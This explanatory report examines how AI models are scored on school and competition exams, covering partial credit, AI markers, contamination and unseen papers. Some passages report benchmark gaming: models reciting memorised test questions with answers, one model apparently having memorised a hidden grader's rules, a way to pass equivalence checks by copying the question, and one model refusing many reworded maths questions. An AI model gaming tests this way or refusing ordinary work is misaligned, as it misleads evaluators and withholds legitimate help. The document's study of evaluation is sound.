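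In one question, students had to multiply out two brackets to get 5x + 35 + 3x − 6, then collect the terms to get 8x + 29. Examiners gave one of the two marks for either 8x or 29, so a student who added the 6 instead of subtracting it and wrote only 8x + 41 would have earned a mark. Two of the 40 exam questions have this form.

Another item asked for the product of two brackets, which is x² + 5x − 8x − 40, or x² − 3x − 40 once the terms are collected. Under the mark scheme, three correct terms out of four earn the method mark, so a student who writes x² + 5x − 8x + 40 gets it. But x² − 3x + 40 with no working earns nothing, although it is the same mistake with the terms collected. Four of the 40 questions are of this type.

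On questions like these, a model that gives only a final answer loses marks that a student who made the same slip would keep. The 2019 network could give only final answers because its training answers contained no working. Testers can avoid the problem by asking current models to show their working.

### How much partial credit could change the grade

Nobody can mark the network's other wrong answers now, because the paper doesn't list them. But it's possible to work out how much partial credit could have mattered. If the 26 wrong answers earned an average fraction f of their marks, the score would be

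(14 + 26f) ÷ 40

This assumes all 40 questions carried equal marks, which they did not. The table applies the formula to Edexcel's November 2012 linear Higher grade boundaries, where a C started at 46 marks out of 200, a B at 83 and an A at 120.

| f | Score | Equivalent out of 200 | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35% | 70 | C |
| 0.1 | 41.5% | 83 | B |
| 0.25 | 51% | 102.5 | B |
| 0.47 | 66% | 131 | A |

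On these boundaries, the network would have got a B if just six of its wrong answers had each earned one mark out of two.

The last row is close to an upper limit. The six questions known to come from the November 2012 paper carried 13 marks, seven of them for method. A student who used a valid method every time but got every final answer wrong would have earned, on average, 47% of a question's marks. The network can't have come close to this, since it showed no working and its one published wrong answer earned nothing. Its f was probably much nearer to 0 than to 0.25, though 0.1 is conceivable.

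The equal-weight formula may understate the effect for a model that shows its working, because longer questions are usually harder and carry more method marks. On item 20, a sum of two algebraic fractions, two of the three marks were for method, so a student with the wrong final answer could earn as much as one who factorised y² − 10y + 16 correctly.

Giving marks for correct steps can produce a very different score from checking only the final answer. In *Using Large Language Models in Physics Education*, Donaldson, Nawaz and colleagues (2026) gave university-level problems to models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. On an 11-mark question about electromagnetism, almost every model in the first round scored ten marks (90.9%). These models did the main calculation correctly but gave the wrong direction for the electric current. A program that checked only the direction would have given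 them all zero.

Whether a model should get partial credit depends on what the score is for. Students' totals include marks for incomplete answers, so a tester who reports a grade should give the model the same kind of credit for a fair comparison. Someone who wants to know how often the model's answers are safe to use will care more about the share that are entirely correct. Testers can easily report both numbers.

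### Correct answers that a program rejects

Saxton and colleagues scored the generated questions by exact match. Examiners are much more flexible about how students write an answer. Edexcel accepted 5(2a + 1), 5 × (2a + 1), (2a + 1)5 and 5(1 + 2a) for the same one-mark factorisation on the June 2012 paper. An exact-match program with only the first of these in its answer file would reject the other three.

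Exact-match grading did little harm to the 2019 network on the generated questions, because the network had learned to write answers in the stored format. It could be much more of a problem for a model trained on other data. The dataset writes powers with two asterisks, so a model that correctly simplified x¹⁰ × x³ to `x^13` would get no credit if the stored answer was `x**13`.

Saxton and colleagues don't say whether a person or a program marked the 40 exam answers. If a program did, more than 14 could have been correct. The network's factorisation began with an unnecessary 1. If it had written 1(y − 2)(y − 8), the answer would have been correct but would not have matched (y − 2)(y − 8).

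For answers that can take more than one form, the researchers suggested storing several versions of each or using a measure such as BLEU, which scores how closely a translation's wording matches a reference. Storing several versions would help, but similarity is a poor guide to marks in algebra. Ignoring spaces, (y + 2)(y + 8) and the network's (y − 2)(y + 4) each differ from the correct factorisation in two of its ten characters, but only the first earns a mark.

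A program can instead test whether two expressions are mathematically equal, for example by subtracting one from the other and checking that the result simplifies to zero. This accepts every correct form, but it also accepts answers that aren't in the form the question requires. A model asked to factorise y² − 10y + 16 could pass by copying out the expression, because it equals its factorisation. Of the 40 exam questions, 25 ask for an expression to be simplified, factorised or expanded. A model that copied out all 25 expressions and got everything else wrong would score 62.5%, which is an A on the November 2012 boundaries. The program therefore also has to check the form of the answer.

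### Blanks, guesses and negative marking

In GCSE maths, a blank and a worthless answer both earn nothing. Under the 2012 marking principles, students are rewarded for what they can do "rather than penalised for omissions", and no question deducts marks for an error. Students lose nothing by guessing, but some still leave blanks because they run out of time or give up. Models rarely leave blanks. The 2019 network was trained only on questions that had answers, so nothing in its training taught it to skip a question.

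Guessing is unlikely to help much when the answer is an algebraic expression, but it matters in multiple-choice exams. On questions with k options, a candidate who guesses blindly gets one in k right. The traditional correction for this is

corrected score = R − W ÷ (k − 1)

where R is the number of right answers and W the number of wrong ones. The science program Aristo got 109 right and 10 wrong on its Grade 8 test. With four options per question, the corrected score is 109 − 10/3 = 105.7, or 89% instead of 92%. The correction makes a much larger difference to low scores. Aristo's 41% on Grade 12 questions in 2016 would fall to about 21%.

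The formula assumes that every wrong answer was a blind guess, which is often untrue. Candidates who can rule out two of the options still gain from guessing. Those who choose a tempting wrong option because they believe it is right lose marks even though they didn't guess.

Some exams build a penalty into the scoring and tell candidates about it in advance, which is known as negative marking. Candidates then have to decide when to abstain, that is, to leave a question blank. If a right answer earns one mark, a wrong answer loses c marks and a blank earns zero, a candidate whose chance of being right is p can expect

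p − c(1 − p)

marks from answering. This is positive only if p is greater than c ÷ (1 + c). With a penalty of a quarter of a mark, it pays to answer when the chance of being right is above 20%. With a penalty of a full mark, it has to be above 50%.

The AMC 10 and AMC 12, the American maths contests on which OpenAI tested GPT-4, discourage guessing by giving credit for blanks. Each has 25 questions with five options, and a right answer earns 6 points, a blank 1.5 and a wrong answer 0. A candidate who hands in an empty paper gets 37.5 points, and one who guesses every answer averages 30. GPT-4's score of 30 on the AMC 10 doesn't prove it was guessing, but it was lower than the score for an empty paper.

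Negative marking can separate models that GCSE marking treats as equal. Suppose two models each answer 60 of 100 one-mark questions correctly, but the first gets the other 40 wrong and the second leaves them blank. Both score 60 under GCSE rules. With a penalty of one mark per wrong answer, the first scores 20 and the second still scores 60. This difference matters to anyone planning to rely on the answers. But the test is fair only if the model is told about the penalty and may leave questions blank. The model's score also can't be compared with the scores of students who had no reason to leave blanks.

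### Right answers from wrong reasoning

All-or-nothing marking of final answers can also be too generous. A student who simplifies 16/64 by crossing out the two sixes gets 1/4, which happens to be correct. The same trick turns 36/64 into 3/4, which is wrong. In 2012 Edexcel told examiners to award no marks if the working clearly showed that a correct answer came from an incorrect method. Donaldson and colleagues followed a similar rule in their physics tests and gave zero when a model forced the correct final value out of flawed steps.

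The 2019 network showed no working, so it could earn hardly any method marks, but it also couldn't lose marks for bad methods. Nobody saw how it reached its 14 correct answers, so there is no way to tell how many an examiner would have accepted with the working attached.

In 2025, the best models did about as well as top human competitors on contests that check only a final number, but far worse when they had to show their reasoning in full proofs. For *Proof or Bluff?* (2025), Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues had human experts mark several models' solutions to the six problems of that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, scored about 25%, and all the others scored below 5%. Only a few months later, models from DeepMind and OpenAI achieved gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which also requires written proofs.

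Marking the full solution has a drawback too, because a model can lose marks for leaving out something it treated as obvious. In the physics study, models repeatedly lost marks on one question for not stating that light is an electromagnetic wave. Donaldson and colleagues blamed this mainly on a peculiarity of the mark scheme rather than a misunderstanding of physics. Students who practise on past papers learn to write such things down, so exams partly measure knowledge of what examiners want to see.

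### Who should mark

Full solutions need a marker who can follow an argument, usually a person or a language model. Human markers often disagree, especially about essays. In Estonia's school-leaving essay exam, two markers read each essay, and a third steps in if their marks differ by more than 30%. *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (Karjus, Allkivi and colleagues, 2026) reports that 5.5% of essays needed a third marker in 2023 and 8.5% in 2024. Students appealed against 96 marks in 2024, and 60% of the appeals succeeded. That success rate doesn't mean most marks were wrong, because only students who think their mark is too low are likely to appeal.

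Early language models marked physics poorly. Donaldson and colleagues had several models mark solutions written by GPT-4o, and compared their marks with a human marker's. They fitted a straight line to each model's results. From those lines, the table gives the mark each model would typically award to solutions that the human scored at 0%, 50% and 100%.

| Marking model | Date of marking | Human mark 0% | Human mark 50% | Human mark 100% |
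|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | March 2025 | 88% | 94% | 99% |
| o3-mini-high | March 2025 | 31% | 66% | 100% |
| ChatGPT-5.1 | January 2026 | 31% | 65% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | January 2026 | 10% | 55% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | January 2026 | 2% | 50% | 98% |

All of these models had the mark scheme. OpenAI's o1 barely distinguished between worthless and perfect solutions, so a tester who relied on it would have given almost any model a top grade. The later models marked much better, although ChatGPT-5.1 was still generous to weak solutions. Part of the improvement may be because the 2025 models marked three solutions at once and the 2026 models marked them one at a time.

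Partial credit remained the hardest part. When the researchers gave models handwritten solutions to mark, the models nearly always marked perfect ones correctly, but their marks for flawed ones were less accurate and slightly too high. One flawed solution used 0.16 m for a distance the question gave as 0.15 m. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave it four marks out of five, and the human marker gave it one. The human was not obviously right. Under Edexcel's 2012 rules for GCSE maths, a student who misreads a number loses the accuracy marks but can keep the method marks, and Donaldson and colleagues acknowledge that another human marker might have used different criteria.

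The largest test on GCSE-style questions had much better results for AI markers. Fox, Samra and Jung (2026), in *LLM Performance on a Real, Double-Marked GCSE Benchmark*, used 32,534 student answers to 328 questions in English, maths and the sciences. Two qualified examiners had marked each answer independently. The researchers then asked whether models agreed with the examiners as closely as the examiners agreed with each other. They measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa:

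κ = 1 − Σ(i − j)²Oᵢⱼ ÷ Σ(i − j)²Eᵢⱼ

Here Oᵢⱼ is the share of answers that got i marks from one marker and j from the other, and Eᵢⱼ is the share we would expect if the two sets of marks were unrelated. Kappa is 1 when the marks are identical and 0 when agreement is no better than chance. Because the differences are squared, one disagreement of three marks counts as much as nine disagreements of one mark.

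| Subject | Best model | Model with examiners | Examiners with each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | GPT-5.5 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| Maths | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Sciences | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.74 | 0.69 |

In maths, where 44% of the answers included handwriting, the best model was about level with a second examiner. Its lead of 0.02 has a 95% interval that starts at zero, and Fox and colleagues chose the best of several models after seeing the results, which tends to overstate the best model's performance. The English result is based on only eight questions. All three researchers work for Medly AI, and the answers came from the company's own mock exams, so a replication by an exam board would be valuable.

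The study also tested the marking of students' work. A marker that is reliable on students' answers could be less reliable on a model's, because the model may make different mistakes and express them more fluently. Donaldson and colleagues' main marking test is more relevant because a model wrote the solutions, but the test used only 18 questions.

The instructions given to an AI marker can matter as much as the choice of model. In *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break*, Habibullah, Alshoibi and colleagues (2026) had models mark a university computer-vision exam that 570 students had taken. Pairs of human markers differed by an average of 2.61 marks out of 35, while the best model was 1.64 marks away from the average of the two humans. This comparison favours the model because averaging cancels out some of the humans' errors, but the model also beat a human marker in a fairer test.

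The researchers then added a short instruction to mark harshly, which included the sentence "Never give partial credit if the task does not run correctly." With this instruction, 14 out of 17 open-weights models (models that anyone can download and run) gave marks that were far too low, and three of the models almost stopped awarding marks. In two runs that the researchers checked by hand, the written explanations for 20% and 43% of the zero scores listed partial credit. The leading closed models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic became stricter but still marked sensibly. On a second exam, the same instruction made seven of the 17 open-weights models more accurate, because they had been too generous before.

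A tester who thinks models deserve no partial credit might well write that rule into the marking instructions. It is safer to have the marker apply the full mark scheme and then count the items that got full marks. This gives the strict score without changing how the marker behaves.

Testers who use an AI marker should also have a person mark some of the same answers, and the sample should contain plenty of wrong ones. If a model gets 95% of an exam right, a marker that gives full marks to everything will agree with a human on 95% of the answers, even though it misses every mistake.

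## Whether results carry over to unseen exams

A model's score on an exam paper describes only its work on that paper, however carefully the tester marks it. Most readers also assume that the model would do about as well on next year's paper, and often that it has the skill the examiners set out to measure, such as algebra or reading comprehension.

These claims need different evidence. Marked answers are enough to show that a model can answer a particular paper, although a program that had stored the mark scheme could answer it too. To show that the model can answer next year's paper, we need results on papers it has never seen, preferably several, because one paper may happen to suit it. The claim about skill needs tasks that use the same skill but don't look like exam questions. For example, someone who understands simultaneous equations can set up a pair from two shopping bills, and will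 notice if a pair has no solution.

### From generated questions to published papers

DeepMind's 2019 network trained only on generated questions, so it couldn't have memorised the exam papers. Each correct answer was therefore some evidence that it could apply what it had learned to questions examiners wrote.

Current language models learn from much of the web, including past papers, mark schemes and worked solutions. *Evaluating the Performance of Large Language Models on GAOKAO Benchmark* (2023) collects 2,811 questions from China's gaokao exams of 2010 to 2022 in one dataset, GAOKAO-Bench, with marking criteria for the written questions. A model that has trained on such material may recall an answer instead of working it out.

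Contamination is the presence of test questions or their answers in a model's training data. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) describes several sources, including copies of the test files, teaching materials, and blog posts that explain a solution. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) points out that paraphrases, fragments of solutions and online discussions can still lead a model to the answer after exact copies are deleted. According to *Measuring what Matters* (2025), contamination is likely even when developers act in good faith. Developers also tend to keep whatever methods raise scores on a popular test, so their models become fitted to it even if nobody trains on its questions.

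An unseen exam is one whose questions the model could not access during training or while taking the exam. Access during the exam matters because many AI tools can now search the web.

### Catching a model reciting the test

The most direct check is whether a model can write out test questions that are not in its prompt. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports such a check on four base models, which have learned to continue a text but have not yet been trained as assistants. Each model received a few solved examples and one test question, and could keep writing after it had answered. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out other questions from the same tests in full, with the correct answers. Over the whole experiment, it reproduced 80.1% of GSM8K, a popular set of grade-school maths problems, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 0.8%.

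The researchers then recalculated the scores, counting every recited question as wrong. ERNIE's GSM8K score fell from 91.2% to 17.2%. Its true ability is probably in between, since it could presumably have solved some of the recited questions without having seen them. None of the four models recited anything from MATH-500, a set of harder maths problems. On the English part of AGIEval, which draws on admission and qualification exams, they recited between 0.9% and 3.8% of the questions.

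A model that reproduces a question was almost certainly trained on it, but failing to reproduce it doesn't rule that out. The check counted only matches of the complete question and answer, ignoring differences in capitalization and spacing, so it would miss cases where the model had learned the method from a question without memorizing the wording.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* also looks for signs that models have memorised marking rules, as a school exam candidate might memorise the mark scheme. One computer task asked for a harmonisation in the style of a Bach chorale and gave no limits on how high or low each voice could go. When the researchers asked the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro to list its instructions, it included the vocal ranges that the hidden marking program checked. An automatic judge found at least one apparent hidden rule in its lists for 34 of 66 tasks, compared with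 six for its predecessor, Kimi K3. Some of these could be good guesses, since harmony textbooks give standard vocal ranges, but guessing alone doesn't easily explain such a large increase.

### Papers written after the model

A tester can largely avoid the problem by using an exam written after the model's release. Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) did this in *MathArena* with maths competitions, which have new questions every year. When a competition takes place, they transcribe and check the questions, then run each model with its maker's recommended settings, usually within hours and always within a few days. For competitions with numerical answers, each model attempts every question four times and they report the average. A program compares the answers with the official ones, and a person checks any answer on which the program and an AI judge disagree. The public results flag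 every model released after the competition. By the time of the paper, they had tested more than 50 models on 162 problems.

They also used the new competitions to find out how much scores on older ones were inflated. The American AIME contest had published its 2024 questions well before many of the models appeared. One year's questions may be harder than the other's, so the researchers used human results to adjust for difficulty. For example, if students at a certain percentile got 50% in 2025 and 55% in 2024, a model that got 50% in 2025 should get about 55% in 2024. A 2024 score of 70% would suggest contamination.

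Many models scored 10 to 20 percentage points higher on the 2024 AIME than this method predicts, and one, QwQ-Preview-32B, scored about 40 points higher. The gap was much smaller for the HMMT, another American contest. Balunovic and colleagues think developers were less likely to include HMMT questions in training data because the contest is less prominent.

Tests on school-leaving and entrance exams have found smaller effects. In *mmJEE-Eval* (2025), which uses India's entrance exam for elite engineering colleges, GPT-5 scored 5.3 points lower on the 2025 paper than on those from 2019 to 2024. OpenAI's o3 scored 4.7 points lower and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro 4.3 points lower, while open models scored about the same on both. The drops may reflect modest contamination, but a slightly harder paper would have had the same effect. They could also be partly due to chance, since with 190 questions,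 a score near 80% has a margin of error of almost six points either way.

An exam's difficulty can change a lot from one year to the next. In *Measuring the Partial-Credit Gap*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on Vietnam's school-leaving exams. In Economics and Law, a mark of 6 out of 10 was higher than those of 8% of students in 2025 and 74% in 2026. After allowing for such changes, the researchers found no significant drop in the models' performance on the 2026 exams across ten subjects. They call this a null result rather than proof that there was no contamination. The strongest models could hardly have shown a drop, because two of them got full marks on eight of the 18 complete exams.

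Both this study and MathArena assume that exams that are harder for students are also harder for models. If that is wrong, the adjustment can create a false sign of contamination or hide a real one.

An exam held after a model's stated knowledge cutoff, the date at which most of its training text ends, may still be in its training data. Developers can add material in later stages of training, so it is safer to go by the release date. Google gave January 2025 as the cutoff for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and released the model in February 2026. The 2025 International Physics Olympiad took place between those dates, in July, and *Perfect score on IPhO 2025 theory by Gemini agent* (2026) warns that it would be too optimistic to rule out contamination on the basis of the cutoff. Even after release, a company can update a model that it runs on its own computers, whereas a model the tester has already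 downloaded stays the same.

Leaving exam questions out of a public dataset stops future models from learning them from that dataset, but models could still learn them from copies already online. *Pass or Fail?* (2026), which covers two Greek exams, leaves one exam's 2019 papers and the other's 2026 papers out of its public dataset, and acknowledges that contamination can't be ruled out entirely.

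### Newly written parallel questions

Testers who don't want to wait for the next exam can write new questions on the same topics and at the same level. If a model does much better on the published questions than on the new ones, it has probably memorised some of the published ones. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) cites a study of this kind on grade-school maths, which attributed part of the models' drop in accuracy to memorisation.

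MathArena now writes new questions every month. Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) explain in *Beyond Benchmarks* that they retired the competitions because models were scoring too close to full marks and contamination was a concern. For their ArXivMath test, a language model extracts questions with a single definite answer from recent research papers, and a person checks them. Each set stays in use for three months. The models can run calculations on a local computer but have no internet access, since a search could turn up the source paper.

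The table shows the percentage of correct answers for five models on three successive sets from 2026.

| Model | August | September | October |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 96.5 | 91.5 | 90.4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 86.0 | 82.1 | 79.8 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 82.5 | 87.7 | 83.0 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64.9 | 64.2 | 45.7 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 | 43.9 | 45.3 | 38.3 |

All five models scored lower in October than in September, so the October questions were probably somewhat harder. Kimi's score fell much more than the others, possibly because it had seen some of the older exam papers. But with about 50 questions in each set, chance alone could barely produce a drop of that size. Dekoninck and colleagues report that models almost always score about the same on question sets from before and after the models' release, which suggests that contamination has had little effect on this test.

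The difficult part of writing new questions for a school exam is making them as hard as the old ones. Only a trial with students can confirm that the two sets are equally hard. Exam boards run such trials routinely, but few AI researchers have access to several hundred 16-year-old students.

### Reworded and renumbered questions

Changing existing questions takes less work than writing new ones. A tester could replace x² + 5x − 24 = 0 with x² + 5x − 36 = 0. A model that had only memorised the solutions 3 and −8 would get the new equation wrong, while a student who could solve the old one should find 4 and −9 just as easily. The tester does need to check the new numbers. With 23 instead of 24, the equation no longer has whole-number solutions, and accuracy might drop only because the question had become harder.

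*Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* cites a 2025 study in which changing the numbers in the questions reduced accuracy by 51.55% in the worst case. The strongest recent models can lose much less accuracy. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) applied 13 transformations to AIME questions from 2024 and 2025. Accuracy fell by an average of 3% for GPT-5.4 and 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but by 47% and 53% for the open models Qwen3-30B and Nemotron-7B.

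These drops are hard to interpret as evidence of memorisation, because many of the transformations used ciphers or reversed text. A model could fail to decode a question that it would have solved in plain English, and every model did fairly well when the researchers only substituted words. Claude 4.6 Opus lost 52%, mainly because it refused to answer many of the questions, and the average does not distinguish refusals from mathematical errors.

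Changing the task itself is closer to what happens between one year's exam and the next. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* describes 89 programming tasks with altered requirements or starting code, and new tests to match. Kimi K3.1 Pro solved 83.8% of the originals and 68.0% of the altered versions, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fell from 75.8% to 62.5%. Both still solved most of the altered tasks, so familiarity with the originals can explain only part of their success. Some of the altered tasks may also have been harder, which could account for part of the drop.

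A model that still answers correctly when the numbers in a question are changed has not simply stored the answers. But it may have learned a fixed procedure for each type of question, and the same procedure usually works with the new numbers. Balunovic and colleagues prefer new competition problems for this reason.

### The gaokao, 2024 to 2026

In June 2024 the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory tested models on that year's gaokao, and *GAOKAO-Eval* (Lei, Liang and colleagues, 2024) describes the precautions. The laboratory used six open models released before the exam and, for comparison, OpenAI's GPT-4o. It collected the papers online as soon as the exam was over, and left the images out of the Chinese, maths and English papers. Fifty-four experienced teachers marked the written answers without knowing that AI had produced them.

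The models averaged 67% in Chinese, 81% in English and 36% in maths, according to The Star's *AI scores high in China's 'gaokao' language tests, low in maths* (2024). Global Times' *AI models get poor score when tackling gaokao questions* (2024) reported a best total of 303 out of 420 for the three subjects and a best maths mark of 75 out of 150. The markers thought the models remembered formulas well but applied them badly.

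The laboratory's own entrant, a version of its InternLM2 model trained on gaokao questions, got the best maths mark. Lei and colleagues report that this model scored 84.9% on GAOKAO-Bench, the collection of past questions. On the new papers it came third overall, behind GPT-4o, which scored 296 out of 420, so it earned no more than about 70%. The two tests covered different subjects, so part of the difference may have nothing to do with memorisation, but a forecast based on the past papers would still have been much too high.

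Two years later the scores were far higher. For its June 2026 test, the *Yangcheng Evening News* gave eight models a full set of papers. It used each model's web version in its longest thinking mode. Every model got the same prompt and one attempt, with no follow-up questions. Two experienced teachers marked the essays and other written answers blind. Claude Opus 4.8 tied with Spark X2, a model from the Chinese company iFlytek, for the highest total on the physics track, with 708 out of 750.

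Even if all 42 marks that each model lost were in maths, it would have scored 108 out of 150, well above the best mark of 75 in 2024. So the improvement is real unless the models had help, which the test was not designed to rule out. The newspaper doesn't say whether the models could search the web. It published the results on 24 June, more than two weeks after the exam, when copies of the questions were already circulating.

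The newspaper had pieced the questions together from several of those online copies and warned that they might not match the real papers exactly. It also had no complete Guangdong geography paper, so it used one from Shandong province. This substitution affected the history-track totals, which include geography, but not the physics-track total of 708, which consists of Chinese, maths, English, physics, chemistry and biology.

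Another report from the same month shows how much such tests can differ. The technology outlet Zhidongxi's *从高考数学满分到AI辅助填志愿，国产大模型走到哪一步了？* (2026) gave full marks on two national maths papers to Yuanbao, an assistant from the Chinese company Tencent. A week later, the *Yangcheng Evening News* quoted a maths educator who expected AI to reach full marks in about a year. Zhidongxi also used questions that people had posted online from memory, one of which named the wrong variable, and its article reads almost like advertising. It prints some of Yuanbao's solutions and points out small gaps in the reasoning, but a controlled test would be much better evidence.

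### Two Korean exams

South Korea's university entrance exam has been used to test models on unseen questions. The government isolates the question writers for about 40 days before the exam and publishes the papers on exam day. Pyeon, Heo and colleagues used the maths paper of 13 November 2025 in *Evaluating Large Language Models on the 2026 Korean CSAT Mathematics Exam* (2025). They chose 24 models that were already available and finished transcribing the paper within two hours of its release. Students answer 22 common questions and eight from one of three options, but the models answered the questions from all three, for a total of 46.

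When the questions were given as text and the instructions in Korean, scores ranged from 21.7 for Llama 4 Maverick to 100 for GPT-5 Codex. The paper describes these scores as points out of 152, rescaled to 100. But scores such as 97.8 and 95.7 match 45 and 44 correct answers out of 46, and don't match any whole number of points out of 152. The scores are best read as percentages of questions answered correctly, not as the marks a student would have received.

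The settings greatly affected the scores. GPT-5 scored between 82.6 and 100 on the same questions, depending mainly on how much reasoning the researchers allowed it. Kimi K2 Thinking scored 82.6 but took 565 minutes. When the researchers limited the models to 152 minutes, in proportion to the time students get, its score fell to 12.5.

A year later, Jung (2026), a journalist at *The Korea Times*, ran a less formal test on the new papers, reported in *It takes only minutes for AI tool to ace all English, math*. Jung gave three AI tools the 28 English reading questions and all 46 maths questions, and checked the answers against the official key.

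| Tool | English correct (of 28) | Maths correct (of 46) | Wrong | Unanswered or unconfirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 (paid) | 28 | 46 | 0 | 0 |
| Perplexity (free) | 27 | 44 | 1 | 2 |
| ChatGPT (free) | 28 | 32 | 2 | 12 |

The free tools' missing answers are weak evidence of how well they do maths. Perplexity skipped two questions because it couldn't reliably read a chart and a graph from the uploaded files. ChatGPT marked 12 maths answers as unconfirmed and got 32 of the 34 it committed to right. The same tools might have scored differently if the tester had typed out the questions and described the figures.

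Claude had an advantage over students, who have no computer in the exam. According to its output, it ran Python, a programming language, on two probability questions to list every possible combination and check its answers. The result therefore describes a model with a programming tool, which is how many people now use models, but it isn't directly comparable with students' results.

MathArena's results up to October include Opus 5.5, so the November questions were almost certainly not in its training data. It is harder to rule out that the tools looked up the answers online, because Jung published the results the day after the exam, when the official answers were public, and the article doesn't say whether the tools could search the web. It does say that settings and tool use were not standardised and that the exercise was not a controlled ranking.

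### What a new paper can show about the next one

If Claude worked out its answers without looking them up, how well should it do on the following year's paper? A simple calculation gives a rough idea. Suppose that it has the same chance p of getting each question right, and that before the test every value of p from 0 to 1 seemed equally likely. After 74 correct answers out of 74, the probability of another perfect score on 74 similar questions is

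∫p¹⁴⁸ dp ÷ ∫p⁷⁴ dp = 75/149 ≈ 0.50

with both integrals running from 0 to 1. The expected score is 74 × 75/76, or about 73. One perfect paper is thus strong evidence that the model will do extremely well on the next, but only weak evidence that it will get full marks again. The calculation is probably a little pessimistic, because it ignores everything else that people know about the model.

The controlled test of November 2025 makes the forecast more reliable. Different models got full marks on two successive Korean maths papers, and none of the 24 models tested on the earlier paper could have trained on its questions. The perfect score in 2025 was the best of many results, so it overstates what a typical model could do, but several other models also scored above 90. It is reasonable to expect near-perfect marks from the strongest models on future papers of this kind.

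The words "of this kind" matter because a new exam can be very similar to old ones. Examiners want results to be comparable from year to year, so they keep to the same syllabus and much the same structure. Each question number on the Korean maths exam kept the same format and number of points from 2022 to 2026. Pyeon and colleagues relied on this when they prepared their template before the exam. They also claim that no model could have trained on similar problems, but this doesn't follow from the secrecy of the new questions, because anyone could have seen years of earlier questions on the same topics in the same positions.

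Even questions written to be original can closely resemble ones already online. Balunovic and colleagues searched for the 30 questions from the 2025 AIME and found similar versions of eight. Most of the eight were among the easier questions, and they didn't change the overall results. The overlap is likely to be greater in an ordinary school exam, because there are a limited number of ways to set a standard task such as factorising a quadratic.

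Results on a new exam that resembles past papers still have some value. Students also prepare with past papers, and a teacher who wants help with next year's exam needs a model that can handle the usual questions. But only new kinds of question can distinguish a model that understands the subject from one that has learned a reliable procedure for each familiar type.

Changing an exam's format isn't enough to make it a test of unseen material. In 2025 Vietnam introduced questions with four true-or-false statements that examiners mark together, but the biology and history in them were not new. Nguyen and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 each earned 97% of the available marks across the reformed exams.

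In August 2026, 25 of the 57 questions in MathArena's ArXivMath test came from papers that had settled an open problem, so nobody had published the answers until shortly before the test. MathArena also runs BrokenArXiv, which asks models to try to prove false statements. A model earns full credit for recognising that a statement is false and none for claiming to have proved it. School exams almost never ask for a proof of a false statement, and a candidate who had only learned procedures would probably attempt one.

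Claude Opus 5.5, the model with the perfect Korean score, got between 80% and 86% on the three ArXivMath sets and between 77% and 78% on BrokenArXiv, where a model that always said it couldn't find a proof would get 67%. Its ability in maths clearly extends well beyond familiar exam questions, and past exam papers can't explain it. The evidence for this comes from the research questions, and a perfect exam score alone would not have shown it. This evidence doesn't cover the 28 English questions, which would need their own test with unfamiliar kinds of reading task.

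## Whether models fail on the same questions as students

A maths exam covers only a small sample of the syllabus. Teachers and employers still use the grade to judge skills that weren't tested, because students who have one skill tend to have related ones. Someone who can solve a quadratic equation can almost always multiply out a bracket. If skills are correlated differently in a model, the same score supports different conclusions. Saxton and colleagues predicted in 2019 that a network would make different errors from students, and researchers have since compared models and students question by question.

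### What the same total predicts

Suppose an exam has 20 easy questions and 20 hard ones, each worth one mark, and a student and a model both score 20. The student gets nearly all the easy questions right, while the model's correct answers are scattered across both easy and hard questions.

| | Easy items right | Hard items right | Total | Chance on a new easy item | Chance on a new hard item |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
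| Student | 18 of 20 | 2 of 20 | 20 | about 90% | about 10% |
| Model | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 | 20 | about 50% | about 50% |

The model would fail about half of new easy items. Someone who knows only its total, and who thinks of it as a student, would expect it to get nine out of ten of them right, and would underestimate it on hard items. Comparing its total with students' average marks on the same items wouldn't reveal these errors, because that method adds up the marks before comparing them.

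Item response theory expresses such predictions as a formula. In its two-parameter form, the probability that a candidate gets an item right is

P = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

where θ (theta) is the candidate's ability, b is the item's difficulty on the same scale, and a is the item's discrimination, meaning how sharply the chance of success rises with ability.

In the example, let a be 1.5 for every item, and let b be −1.5 for the easy items and 1.5 for the hard ones. A student with θ = 0 then has a chance of

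1 ÷ (1 + exp(−1.5 × 1.5)) = 0.90

on each easy item and 0.10 on each hard one, so the expected marks are 18 and 2. When all items have the same discrimination, the best estimate of ability depends only on the total. The model therefore also gets θ = 0, and the formula gives it a 90% chance on a new easy item.

This is wrong because the formula assumes that each item is equally difficult for students and models, and this model does no better on the easy items than on the hard ones. The item-by-item results would expose the mistake, because a student with θ = 0 would get ten or fewer of the easy items right only about once in 200,000 attempts.

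An item's discrimination may also differ between groups. In the personality questionnaire that Sühr and colleagues use as their example, open-mindedness accounts for about 36% of the variation in people's answers to an item about being inventive, but the figure could be quite different for language models.

### Testing whether an item favours one group

An item shows differential item functioning if candidates of equal ability but from different groups have different chances of getting it right. For instance, a wordy maths problem may be harder for students who are still learning the language than for fluent speakers who are equally good at maths. Checking each item for such differences is a way to test measurement invariance.

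Test designers use these checks widely, but a difference between groups doesn't always mean that an item is bad. In *Finding Words Associated with DIF*, Maeda and Lu (2025) used data on 42,180 items written for school tests in English and maths, and trained language models to predict from an item's wording which groups it would favour. Many of the words that predicted a difference came from minor topics that the designers had included on purpose.

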